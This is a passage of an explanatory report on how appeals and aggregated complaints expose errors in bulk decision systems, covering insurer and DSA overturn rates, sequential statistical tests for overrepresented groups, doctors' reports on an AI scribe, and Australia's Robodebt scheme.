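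The newest data are harder to use. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports an overturn rate of 67% for 2025. The rate may not have fallen from 80.7%, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, weighted by enrolment. New federal rules require insurers to publish percentages but not the number of requests or appeals, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% of denials need not say whether anyone appealed.

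Overturn rates also depend on what happens after an appeal. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its denial. Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces don't have this automatic review. Insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. According to KFF, automatic review may encourage Medicare Advantage insurers to examine appeals more carefully.

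### Content moderation in the European Union

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets users complain to a platform about its moderation decisions and then take the dispute to an independent body. On 17 February 2026, the European Commission announced that users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*).

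*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, published on a personal website, tallies more recent figures that the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. These rates cover only decisions that users contested, though the tally calls the reversal rate the nearest thing to a self-graded error rate. YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, receive weaker complaints, or be less willing to admit it was wrong. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints, which may discourage other users from complaining.

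Users took only 14,989 disputes to independent bodies in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. According to the tally, this could reflect stronger cases or platforms' leniency towards themselves, but many of the losses may also have been defaults.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how much defaults matter. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, usually finds for the user if a platform does not send it the disputed content within 30 days. Its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 were as follows:

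| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewers saw the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| Reviewers saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 |

Users won 88% of these cases with defaults included and 59% without them. If the reviewers were right about what they saw, the platforms were wrong in 17% to 88% of all the cases. The reviewed cases also can't be treated as representative of the rest, because platforms determined which content the reviewers saw. Account suspensions were the most common type of dispute, with more than 5,000 eligible cases, but reviewers got the content in fewer than 150. They sided with the user in 35% of those they could review.

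Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report a similar difference at User Rights, a German dispute body where Eder and Russo work. User Rights found against platforms in 84.4% of all concluded cases but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. It also rejected almost half of the 8,749 cases it received as inadmissible, so even the lower percentage covers only cases that passed this screening.

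Some users probably never learn that these bodies exist. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms do too little to tell them, and in about six months it received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest. Users must complete the Centre's form in one of seven languages. Those who win may still get nothing if the platform doesn't follow the ruling. Eder and colleagues report that complainants at User Rights got what they wanted, through either an early correction or a ruling that the platform followed, in 69% of cases against TikTok but under 7% of cases against Meta.

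All these totals combine decisions by software with decisions by people, so they cannot show whether automation makes more mistakes.

### What keeps people from appealing

Interviews can help explain why some people don't appeal, which these statistics leave unexplained. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala and colleagues (2024) studied people seeking land and housing near Chennai, India, and affordable housing near Boston in the United States. Neither process used algorithms, but the researchers chose them because governments are developing algorithms for similar decisions and could build existing inequalities into those systems.

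In India, the researchers held group interviews with 20 applicants, 18 of them women, in three villages, and spoke to officials and staff of a local non-governmental organisation (NGO). The applicants were Irula, an Indigenous community with little land, and wanted a *patta*, the deed a family needs before it can build a house. In the Boston area, the researchers interviewed six applicants, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority employees.

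The Irula applicants lost wages and paid for travel whenever they visited a government office. Officials asked for bribes or claimed never to have received an application. Some women were afraid to speak to officials alone. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election.

Applicants near Boston had a formal right to appeal, but generally had ten days to respond to the housing authority. The authority sent certified letters, even to homeless shelters where people rarely checked the mail. One woman asked about her application regularly for about a decade, then learned that the authority had removed her name and that she would have to reapply.

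Winning an appeal did not always make people more willing to appeal again. A woman from El Salvador successfully challenged a refusal of priority status with a case manager's help, but she didn't understand why the authority had refused her. She said she wouldn't appeal again: "I don't wanna bother anybody." Her case counts as a success in an overturn rate, but she may not challenge the next refusal.

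NGO workers and lawyers did much of the work that made challenges possible. In India, NGO coordinators told families to keep dated copies of their applications, and asked officials to sign the copies at each follow-up meeting so they couldn't deny having seen them. In Boston, a tenant facing the loss of her home might just apologise and promise it wouldn't happen again. A lawyer would explain that the tenant was being treated for depression, and could request a "reasonable accommodation", the legal term for a disability adjustment.

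Karusala and colleagues call this help *accompaniment*, a term from the physician Paul Farmer for support that continues until the person receiving it considers the task finished. Their study is small, and they found many participants through the NGO, lawyers and case managers, so people with no help are probably underrepresented. The study cannot provide a value for *u*, but it gives good reason to doubt that people who don't appeal accept the decision.

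### Property tax appeals and the people who pay for them

Appeals can also make things worse for people who don't appeal. Local governments in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, largely decide how much property tax to raise and then divide it among owners by assessed value, so when one owner wins a lower assessment, the others pay more.

Suppose ten identical houses are worth $160,000 each, but the assessor values them all at $200,000. The owners must pay $40,000 in tax between them, so each pays $4,000, which is fair even though every assessment is too high. Five owners then appeal, and the assessor corrects their values to $160,000. Their bills fall to $3,556, while those of the other five rise to $4,444. The tax is now divided less fairly than before, although every appeal was justified and every reviewer decided correctly.

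In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), the economists Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard examined data on 118 million American homes. Within the same tax jurisdictions, Black and Hispanic residents bore a 10% to 13% higher tax burden for the same public services. Appeals contributed to the gap. In Cook County, Black and Hispanic homeowners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and typically got smaller reductions when they won. The original assessments also contributed, because they failed to reflect differences in house prices between neighbourhoods.

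The same thing can happen wherever people compete for a fixed supply. A family near Boston that wins priority for public housing moves ahead of other families on the waiting list, who may have equally good grounds for priority but no case manager.

### Automatic review, representation and group appeals

An organisation can review decisions automatically, without waiting for anyone to appeal. At €300 per review, the benefits office would have to spend €270,000 to check all 900 unappealed refusals. It could first spend €60,000 on a random sample of 200 and check the rest only if it found many errors. Automatic review works best for mistakes that are visible in the records, since it would not supply a carer's missing payslips. For example, after the HHS Office of Inspector General asked one insurer about an unpaid $108 claim for physical therapy, the insurer found a programming error that might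 have affected 163 other payment requests, without those providers having to appeal.

The automatic review in Medicare Advantage is much narrower. It covers only patients who have already appealed and lost, so it doesn't directly affect the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed in 2024. In property tax, correcting the assessments would do more than making appeals easier, because it would also help owners who never appeal.

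Representation reaches people a better form would not reach, but it can increase inequality if it goes mainly to people who would have appealed anyway. A free property tax lawyer whose clients all come from wealthy areas would raise everyone else's bills. Karusala and colleagues found that the Indian NGO avoided this problem by going door to door to learn which families lacked documents. The Boston lawyers depended more on referrals, and most local legal organisations focused on keeping tenants in their homes rather than helping people whose applications the authority had refused. The interviews strongly suggest that representation helps, but they cannot show how often it changes the outcome.

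Groups can appeal on behalf of people who are unlikely to do so themselves. digiQ, a Slovak organisation, brought disputes to Appeals Centre Europe about posts attacking Roma people, migrants and others. Most were in Slovak and had either escaped the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed. Reviewers disagreed with the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases where they saw the content. digiQ chose which posts to dispute, so this figure is not an error rate for Slovak posts in general, but it does give platforms a specific weakness to investigate.

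Appeals Centre Europe rules only on individual disputes and makes no general policy observations in its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from digiQ and two similar groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out.

Groups can also press for a change in the rules. In India, officials had repeatedly refused widows' benefits to women whose husbands had disappeared, because the women had no death certificates. The women went together to the district's most senior official, attracted press attention and got their benefit cards immediately. Karusala and colleagues leave open whether such exceptions become policy. In the Boston area, legal advocates used housing authorities' public consultations to shorten the period that criminal record checks cover, a change that also applies to people who would never have appealed.

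## How can many individual reports reveal a harm that nobody measured?

Groups such as digiQ choose which disputes to bring. An organisation can also look for patterns across everything it receives, including appeals from strangers to one another. Some legal scholars doubt that anything based on individual cases can control a system that makes decisions in bulk.

### The objection to case-by-case appeals

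In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it stops someone's benefits. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in the 1970s that such hearings could not make a whole benefits programme accurate, fair and prompt. A hearing deals with one claimant, usually someone with the knowledge and energy to ask for it, and the caseworker who made the mistake may never learn the result. Mashaw wanted agencies to manage the quality of all their decisions instead. Citron (2008) argued similarly in *Technological Due Process* that, for automated decisions, carefully structured quality control could partly replace the adversarial hearing.

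The objection is probably strongest for online platforms. Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that regulators wrongly imagine content moderation as a small court system, where moderators apply rules to one post after another. Regulators who think this way give users more and more rights to individual review, which she calls "accountability theater". The most important decisions come before any individual case, for example when a platform chooses its software and how many mistakes of each kind to accept.

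The scale of moderation supports her argument. In three months YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments, according to Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog. If users contested 1% of the comment removals and each proper review took half an hour, YouTube would need about 11,600 full-time reviewers for comments alone.

But quality control has a weakness too, because inspectors usually check a sample of decisions against the files and the rules, and so find the kinds of error they already know about. If a carer had paid the demand, an inspector at the benefits office who opened the file would see a confirmed fraud. An appeal can contain a fact that the file has no field for. The best reply to Mashaw and Douek is therefore to treat appeals as data about the system, as well as requests to fix one decision.

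### Testing for an overrepresented group

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, by Jessica Dai, Paula Gradu, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Benjamin Recht, turns this reply into a statistical test that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people the system affects.

Suppose carers are 10% of the benefits office's claimants but send 20% of the appeals against its demands, or 100 of the 500 in a year. The office first lists the groups it wants to test, which can overlap and need not be demographic. A medicines regulator, for example, could group patients by the batch they received, to find a batch spoiled at the factory. For each group the office needs *μ*₀, the group's share of everyone affected, which is 0.10 for carers. If the files don't record who is a carer, the office has to get *μ*₀ from another source, perhaps a survey, and ask each appellant whether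 they are a carer.

The office then chooses a factor *β* and tests whether the group's long-run share of reports, *μ*, is greater than *βμ*₀. With *β* = 1.5, it tests whether carers send more than 15% of appeals.

Appeals arrive one at a time, and the office will want to check the result after each one. Ordinary significance tests are designed for a single check, and anyone who repeats them often enough will eventually get a "significant" result by chance. The method therefore uses *sequential* tests, which stay valid however often the office checks.

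The more useful of these works like a bet. The office starts with an imaginary stake of 1 on the claim that carers send more than 15% of appeals. After each appeal, it multiplies the stake by

- 1 + *λ*(1 − *βμ*₀) if the appeal came from a carer
- 1 − *λβμ*₀ if it came from anyone else

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly it bets. With *λ* = 0.4, the multipliers are 1.34 and 0.94. If carers send exactly 15% of appeals, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.34 + 0.85 × 0.94 = 1. If they send less, the office loses on average. A stake that grows a lot is therefore evidence that they send more. The running statistic, *ω*, is the logarithm of the stake. In the full method, *λ* changes after each report, using only the reports so far, to make the stake grow almost as fast as the best fixed *λ* would have.

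The alarm threshold comes from Ville's inequality. In a fair or losing bet, the chance that the stake ever reaches *N* times its starting value is at most 1/*N*. If the office tests only carers and accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm (*α* = 0.1), it can raise the alarm when the stake reaches 10 times its starting value.

Testing 20 groups creates 20 chances of a false alarm, so the office divides *α* by 20. It raises the alarm only when some group's stake reaches 20/0.1 = 200, that is, when *ω* reaches ln 200 ≈ 5.3. This *Bonferroni correction* keeps the chance of ever flagging any group by luck at or below 10%.

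If carers keep filing one appeal in five, the stake reaches about 92 after the year's 500 appeals and passes the threshold of 200 after about 590. Without the correction, the alarm would have come after about 255 appeals. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so testing 200 groups instead of 20 would add about 255 appeals.

A simpler sequential test counts the group's reports. With *n* groups, it raises the alarm when the count after *t* reports exceeds

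*tβμ*₀ + ½√(2.07 *t* ln(*n*(2 + log₂ *t*)²/*α*))

The first term is the count expected if the group's share is exactly *βμ*₀, and the second allows for chance and repeated checks. This allowance is large, so in this example the office would wait for about 2,160 appeals, or more than four years.

### From overrepresentation to relative risk

Carers may send disproportionately many appeals because the model harms them more often, or because they appeal more readily than other people. To separate these explanations, let *Y* be the event that a claimant suffers the harm, a wrongful demand, and *R* the event that she reports one. The *relative risk* of a group *G* is its rate of harm divided by the average rate, Pr(*Y* | *G*) / Pr(*Y*). Let *r* = Pr(*R*) / Pr(*Y*) be the number of reports per harm in the whole population, and *r*(*G*) the same ratio within the group. Both ratios include reports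 from people who were mistaken about being harmed.

By Bayes' rule,

*μ*/*μ*₀ = Pr(*R* | *G*) / Pr(*R*) = relative risk × *r*(*G*)/*r*

If the office assumes that *r*(*G*)/*r* is at most *b*, and the test shows that *μ*/*μ*₀ is at least *β*, then the relative risk is at least *β*/*b*.

For carers, *μ*/*μ*₀ is 0.20/0.10 = 2. If they are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average claimant to report a harm they suffer, their relative risk is at least 2/1.25 = 1.6. In that case, the model sends them wrongful demands at least 60% more often than it does the average claimant.

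This treats the 20% as exact, but an alarm at *β* = 1.5 shows only that carers' share exceeds 15%, so the relative risk is at least 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. The office could get an alarm after about 250 appeals by setting *β* at 1.2. But 1.2/1.25 is less than 1, so that alarm would not show that carers were worse off than anyone else.

*b* cannot be estimated from the appeals, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption about *b*. If a carers' association had persuaded its members to appeal twice as readily as average, their double share of appeals would not be evidence of extra harm. The opposite error is harder to notice. If a group has twice the average risk but reports half as readily as average, it sends exactly its expected share of reports, and the test does not detect the extra risk. The people least able to appeal could therefore be missing from this evidence too.

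### Vaccine reports, tested in hindsight

The four researchers tried the method on a harm that doctors had already confirmed. COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, among young men. They took the public reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, and ran the tests on them in the order they arrived in 2021. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, with *α* = 0.1.

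They set *β* at 2 by assuming that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate at which people report anything. Under this assumption, a flagged group must include some real cases. The betting test reached its threshold for two groups:

| *β* | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
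| 3.0 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

The boys came later partly because regulators did not authorise vaccines for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. Doctors first noticed myocarditis through individual case studies, and researchers later confirmed that young men were the worst affected. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* claims only that a running test might have found this with less data.

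The figure of 61 reports also depends partly on the order in which the reports arrived. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test raised its first alarm within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles. The population shares were also approximate. Public data gave vaccination rates by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so the researchers multiplied them.

A more serious limit is that the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that the early case studies could have prompted someone to start the test. That is plausible, but in that case the reports confirmed a suspicion doctors already had. Watching for every possible symptom would require more evidence, but not an impossible amount. With 1,000 symptoms and 29 groups, the threshold for *ω* would rise from about 5.7 to 12.6, so each alarm would need a little over twice as much evidence.

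### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The researchers ran a harder test on mortgage data. In 2021, journalists at The Markup found racial disparities in American mortgage approvals that remained after they controlled for applicants' finances. The researchers used the same 2019 data, limited to three of the largest lenders and about 183,000 applicants. They defined the harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and divided applicants into 115 groups by combinations of race, sex and age.

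Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, refused applicants with healthy finances reported 90% of the time and those in the worst financial position reported 10% of the time. In the second, every refused applicant reported. The third reversed the first pattern, so most reports came from people the lender had better reasons to refuse. The table shows how many reports the betting test needed for its first alarm, averaged over 100 random orderings. The figures in brackets are the true relative risk of the group it flagged.

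| Who reports | *β* = 1.2 | *β* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 (1.70) | 16,425 (1.98) |
| Everyone refused | 519 (1.65) | 9,977 (1.89) |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 (1.65) | 4,629 (1.76) |

Alarms came fastest when the reports were least well-founded. A quick alarm may therefore mean that the system is doing serious harm, or that many people are complaining about something else. The test also took much longer to raise an alarm as *β* rose. At *β* = 1.8, with mostly well-founded reports, one ordering had still produced no alarm after 40,000 reports.

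The flagged groups were worse off in every version, which is encouraging, but the formula *β*/*b* did not guarantee this. When mostly people with poor finances reported, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average, so an alarm at 1.2 guaranteed only that the relative risk was at least 1.2/2.7, or 0.44. On other data, the method might flag groups that are not worse off.

The researchers also tried a counting test with a smaller allowance for chance, which was much faster. But at *β* = 1.6, when most of those reporting had poor finances, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05. With the full allowance, the test never raised an alarm within 40,000 reports at *β* = 1.8 when most reports were well founded. The researchers conclude that the betting test strikes the best balance, and advise starting with a small *β*. Rerunning the test on the same reports with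 larger values is statistically valid and shows how severe the overrepresentation is.

### Harms the test can miss

A test for overrepresented groups can miss a harm that affects everyone equally. If the benefits office's letters frightened every claimant to the same degree, no group would be overrepresented and no stake would grow. The GPT-4o complaints of April 2025 came from users of all kinds, so the test might well have missed that problem. The vaccine officials' usual check, which looks for symptoms reported abnormally often, can catch a general increase like this.

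Small groups take longer to find. Suppose seasonal workers are 1% of claimants and send 2% of appeals, so they are overrepresented by the same factor as carers. With *β* = 1.5 and the best fixed *λ*, the betting test needs about 7,000 appeals to flag them, compared with about 590 for carers. At 500 appeals a year, that would take about 14 years, and the office will probably have replaced the model by then.

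People can also coordinate their reports. Nineteen reports in a row from supposed carers would take a new test past 200. An appeal is difficult to fake because it needs a demand to appeal against, but anyone can fill in an open web form. Much coordination is honest, as when a charity tells its members how to complain, but it still breaks the test's assumption that each report is an independent draw from the same population. The researchers show that other sequential models can relax that assumption, but no formula can distinguish an organiser's influence from a real increase in harm. The office would have to verify a sample of the reports.

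Someone has to define the groups and the harm before the count begins. A test of carers, women and people under 30 will not find a problem that affects people paid in cash. Someone first has to notice that people mention cash pay in their reports, and then add them as a group.

### Aggregated individual reporting

A test like this is only part of what an organisation needs. Dai and colleagues, in the June 2026 version of their position paper, define *aggregated individual reporting* as a scheme with three parts:

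- Reports: people affected by a particular system describe specific experiences with it.
- Aggregation: someone combines the reports over time to evaluate how the system behaves.
- Action: certain results of that evaluation lead the organisation running the scheme to do something.

Well-known collections such as the AI Incident Database don't meet this definition. They mostly gather news stories about many different systems, so you can learn little about any one system by counting the stories. With bug bounties, developers usually fix each reported fault separately. Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations with its model Claude by topic, analyses general use rather than experiences that people chose to report. Dai and colleagues know of no scheme that meets the definition and is in mainstream use for an AI system.

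Social media sometimes reveals harms that nobody measured, but only by accident. Likes and reposts can bring a widespread fault to a company's attention, but posts spread more when the problem is funny or shocking and affects many people, so a mundane flaw that harms a small group is unlikely to be noticed this way.

What a reporting scheme can achieve depends on who runs it. A developer has the most information and can change the system, but it can also withhold the findings. A hospital or employer that buys the system can change how its staff use it and push the supplier for improvements. An outside body can go to the press or to court, but it has little information beyond the reports and often runs out of money. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation collected reports through a browser extension and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos that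 people regretted watching, and that non-English speakers were the worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

The University of California, San Francisco's hospital system has tried the first two parts with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed comments that doctors there typed into one such product, Abridge, between June 2024 and October 2025. As far as they know, theirs was the first study of patient safety risks from scribes in real rather than simulated consultations.

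Doctors used the scribe in 50,123 consultations and commented on 467 of them. The researchers converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used software to group similar ones. They removed groups unrelated to safety, such as praise, then regrouped the remaining 390 comments into clearer groups and read the results. Because nobody had to specify the errors in advance, the method is better suited to unexpected harms than a test of listed groups, but it puts no limit on false alarms.

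The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication. The scribe had misspelled drug names, recorded wrong doses, and left out details of how to taper a drug. Other comments described invented diagnoses, missing discussions of surgical risks, and statements attributed to the wrong person.

The 72 comments amount to about one in 700 consultations, but this is not the rate of medication errors. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any comments at all, and one of them left 151. Doctors may also correct a mistake without reporting it, so notes without comments may still have contained errors. Dai and colleagues describe their results as signals that problems exist, and leave open how common or severe those problems are.

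One doctor could also shape the findings. The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine and seemed to reflect one specialist's efforts. The scribe may handle sleep disorders badly, or this doctor may have been unusually diligent. When the researchers kept at most ten comments per doctor, the sleep group remained. Reviewing a random sample of notes from other sleep specialists would be a better check.

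A separate survey of doctors using several brands of scribe supported the main concerns. Some of the 428 responses from 279 doctors described invented findings and wrongly recorded immunisations. Others said the notes were accurate and the scribe let them concentrate on the patient. A channel that accepted only complaints would have missed most of that benefit, which the hospital has to consider before it switches anything off.

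Neither source included patients, although a wrong dose would harm them. Most patients would not know what the draft said, but one who later read her notes might notice a diagnosis she had never received. A scheme open to patients could collect that evidence.

The study by Dai and colleagues lacked the third part of the scheme. They analysed the comments in hindsight and report no resulting change, although they hope to build software that detects safety problems as they arise. For a scribe, the position paper proposes sending the findings to the company and giving doctors guidance on using the scribe.

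### How well this answers Mashaw and Douek

Aggregating reports addresses the complaint that appeals deal with only one case at a time. A finding that the model harms carers more often than other people is evidence about the choice of weights and threshold, the kind of earlier decision that Douek wants regulators to examine.

This method detects harm late. The benefits office's test raises its alarm after about 590 appeals, 118 of them from carers. If only one wrongly flagged carer in ten appeals, as before, the model has wrongly flagged almost 1,200 carers by then. Reports can't replace testing a system before launch, because people have to suffer the harm before they can report it.

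Aggregation also cannot recover evidence from people who say nothing, so the office still needs quality control based on random samples. Reports can suggest an error that inspectors had not thought of, and inspectors can then measure how common it is among everyone. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2020), in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, similarly conclude that neither courts nor agency managers alone can fix the failings of American mass adjudication. They call for combining outside intervention, oversight by the people concerned and internal management, and draw on a pilot that Ames designed when he ran quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

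Aggregated reporting is still open to the complaint of accountability theatre unless a finding obliges someone to act. Otherwise, an office could publish a monthly chart of its appeals by group and change nothing.

### Deciding in advance what triggers action

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* suggests choosing *β* by starting from the harm. The office decides what relative risk would be unacceptable for any group, makes an assumption about reporting, and multiplies the two. If a relative risk of 1.2 is unacceptable and *b* is 1.25, then *β* is 1.5. It can then write down what will follow from an alarm:

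| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Any group's stake reaches 200 at *β* = 1.5 | Open a system review and investigate 100 random demands to that group within a month |
| More than half of those 100 demands were wrong | Pause all new demands for four weeks |
| Ten appeals mention a feature or harm that is not on the list | A named official reads them and decides whether to add it |

These numbers are policy choices, and other offices could reasonably pick different ones. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that not every harm needs statistics. If a scribe's error leads to a patient receiving ten times the right dose, the hospital should investigate after the first report.

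The response should also depend on how much would be lost by responding to a false alarm. Let *C* be the loss from responding, *H* the harm that the response prevents if the problem is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. Responding is worthwhile when *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

Checking 100 demands at €300 each costs €30,000. If the problem is real, fixing it would save carers €460,000 a year in money they never owed. The review is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 7% chance that the problem is real.

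A four-week pause would delay the collection of about €195,000 that people do owe. Most of this would come in later, but if a tenth became uncollectable, the pause would cost €19,500. If the problem is real, the pause would save carers about €35,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a real problem is above 55%. Counting the missed rent and the weeks spent looking for payslips would lower both thresholds.

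Even with the 10% limit on false alarms, most alarms can be false if few offices have a real problem. Suppose one office in 20 has one, and the test always finds it. Of 1,000 offices, 50 would get a true alarm and up to 95 of the other 950 would get a false one, so as few as about a third of alarms would be right. That is enough to justify a review but not a pause, so the office in the table investigates a sample first. Even a true alarm shows only that a group is overrepresented among reports, so the office also uses the sample to check whether the group's members suffered more harm.

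False alarms do more harm where the system does a lot of good. Pausing a vaccine leaves people exposed to the disease. When officials see an unusual pattern in vaccine reports, they typically start by investigating that vaccine and side effect further and notifying those concerned. Pausing a scribe mostly sends doctors back to typing, though some would make mistakes that the scribe would have prevented.

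The office should publish its triggers before the first appeal arrives. If managers choose them after seeing the results, they can argue that the reports were coordinated, that carers complain too much, or that *β* should have been 2. They may be right, but the office earns €460,000 a year from the error, so it is badly placed to judge. If the triggers are published, outsiders can at least see when one has been met and ask what the office did next.

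## Why did some systems keep running after appeals had exposed the harm?

Australian officials lost hundreds of appeals over how a debt-recovery scheme called Robodebt calculated what people owed, but they kept using the same method. Outsiders could not ask why, because the tribunal that heard the appeals did not publish its rulings. Much of what is now known comes from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023).

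### How the scheme produced false debts

Working-age benefits in Australia depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which many people with part-time or casual work have to report. Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, compared those reports with the income that employers had declared to the tax office for the year. When the figures differed, the person had to explain online. If she didn't reply, or the department didn't accept her explanation, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and recalculated her benefit from those averages.

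Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. (These rates are invented.) A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the 13 fortnights from January to June. She earns nothing while on the benefit, so the $7,800 she receives is correct. But her employer reports that she earned $20,800 and was employed for the whole financial year.

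| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | None (no claim) | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None (no claim) | $300 |

She owes nothing, but the averaged figures show an overpayment of $300 in each of 13 fortnights. The system therefore claims a debt of $3,900 and adds a 10% "recovery fee", bringing the demand to $4,290.

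Income averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year. Carney (2026) reports in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that, according to the department's own data, fewer than one in ten of its clients did. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging also worked badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

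### What the scheme was meant to save

Robodebt was a budget measure, and its predicted savings depended on removing staff from the process. Previously, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment. They often contacted the person and her employer before deciding whether she owed anything. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with minimal human involvement.

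According to the Commission's report, as reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches must contain a great deal of unrecovered debt. But a mismatch doesn't always mean an overpayment, and officers had probably already found most of the real overpayments in the files they chose to review.

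The pilot's results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. But senior officials measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved, and they could report unprecedented results on both to the minister. The savings included false debts that people had paid, as in the invented benefits office.

In-house lawyers had also advised in late 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that went to ministers in 2015 did not mention averaging and promised that the way officials calculated overpayments would not change. The Law Society Journal reports that the Commission found the proposal misleading.

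### How people could appeal

A person who disputed a debt first had to ask for an internal review. If that failed, she could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had two tiers. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who then headed the tribunal, explains how they differed. At the first tier, a tribunal member questioned the applicant in private, usually with nobody there from the department, and the decision was not published. At the second, both sides had to appear, and the tribunal usually published its decision.

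Either side could appeal a first-tier decision to the second tier, but a person whose debt the first tier had cancelled had no reason to. The department's defeats could therefore become public only if the department appealed them.

Few people got as far as the tribunal. People had to find evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier, which nobody had told them to keep. For a time the department deliberately left phone numbers and email addresses off its debt notices. Some people could not respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Markers on their files were supposed to exclude some of them from the scheme or get them more help, but the markers often lapsed.

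At its peak, the scheme raised about 20,000 debts a week, as many as officers had previously raised in a year. It produced 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Carney calculates that about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

### The rulings from March 2017

Terry Carney, a law professor, sat part-time on the tribunal for nearly forty years. On 8 March 2017, he issued the first of five decisions concluding that Robodebt debts were unlawful. He ruled that averaged income could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. Before that decision, he had used a power to require the department to answer specific questions of law, and had invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not answer two of his questions or consider whether averaging was lawful.

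Other tribunal members reached similar conclusions. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten says the Commission counted 424 decisions against averaging. Kyrou counts 431 between 2016 and 2022, and about 114 others in the same period that accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case.

About 79% of these decisions went against averaging. This overturn rate doesn't measure how many of the other debts were wrong, but nobody needed that estimate here. Carney objected to a step that the system used for every averaged debt, so if he was right about one, the department had to reconsider all of them.

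### Who received the rulings, and why they did not act

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme with the Department of Social Services. Its lawyers checked the rulings for errors of law that would justify an appeal and found none, but neither department changed the scheme. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Commission's finding that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

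In May 2018, one official recommended against appealing because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. Others saw a danger in not appealing. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that the Commission heard of an email warning that "it will open up Pandora's box" if Human Services accepted a ruling that had reduced a debt to zero.

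The sums help explain why the department might have preferred to lose appeals quietly. The average debt was about $2,200, so cancelling 431 debts would have cost roughly $950,000, while a public defeat over the method would have put about $1.75 billion at risk.

Information also failed to reach the people who might have acted on it. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the Commission she had not read a key ruling on averaging or the legal advice from 2014. The tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year, she said, and her branch of 400 people could not read them all. The head of the department had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody told them about these ones.

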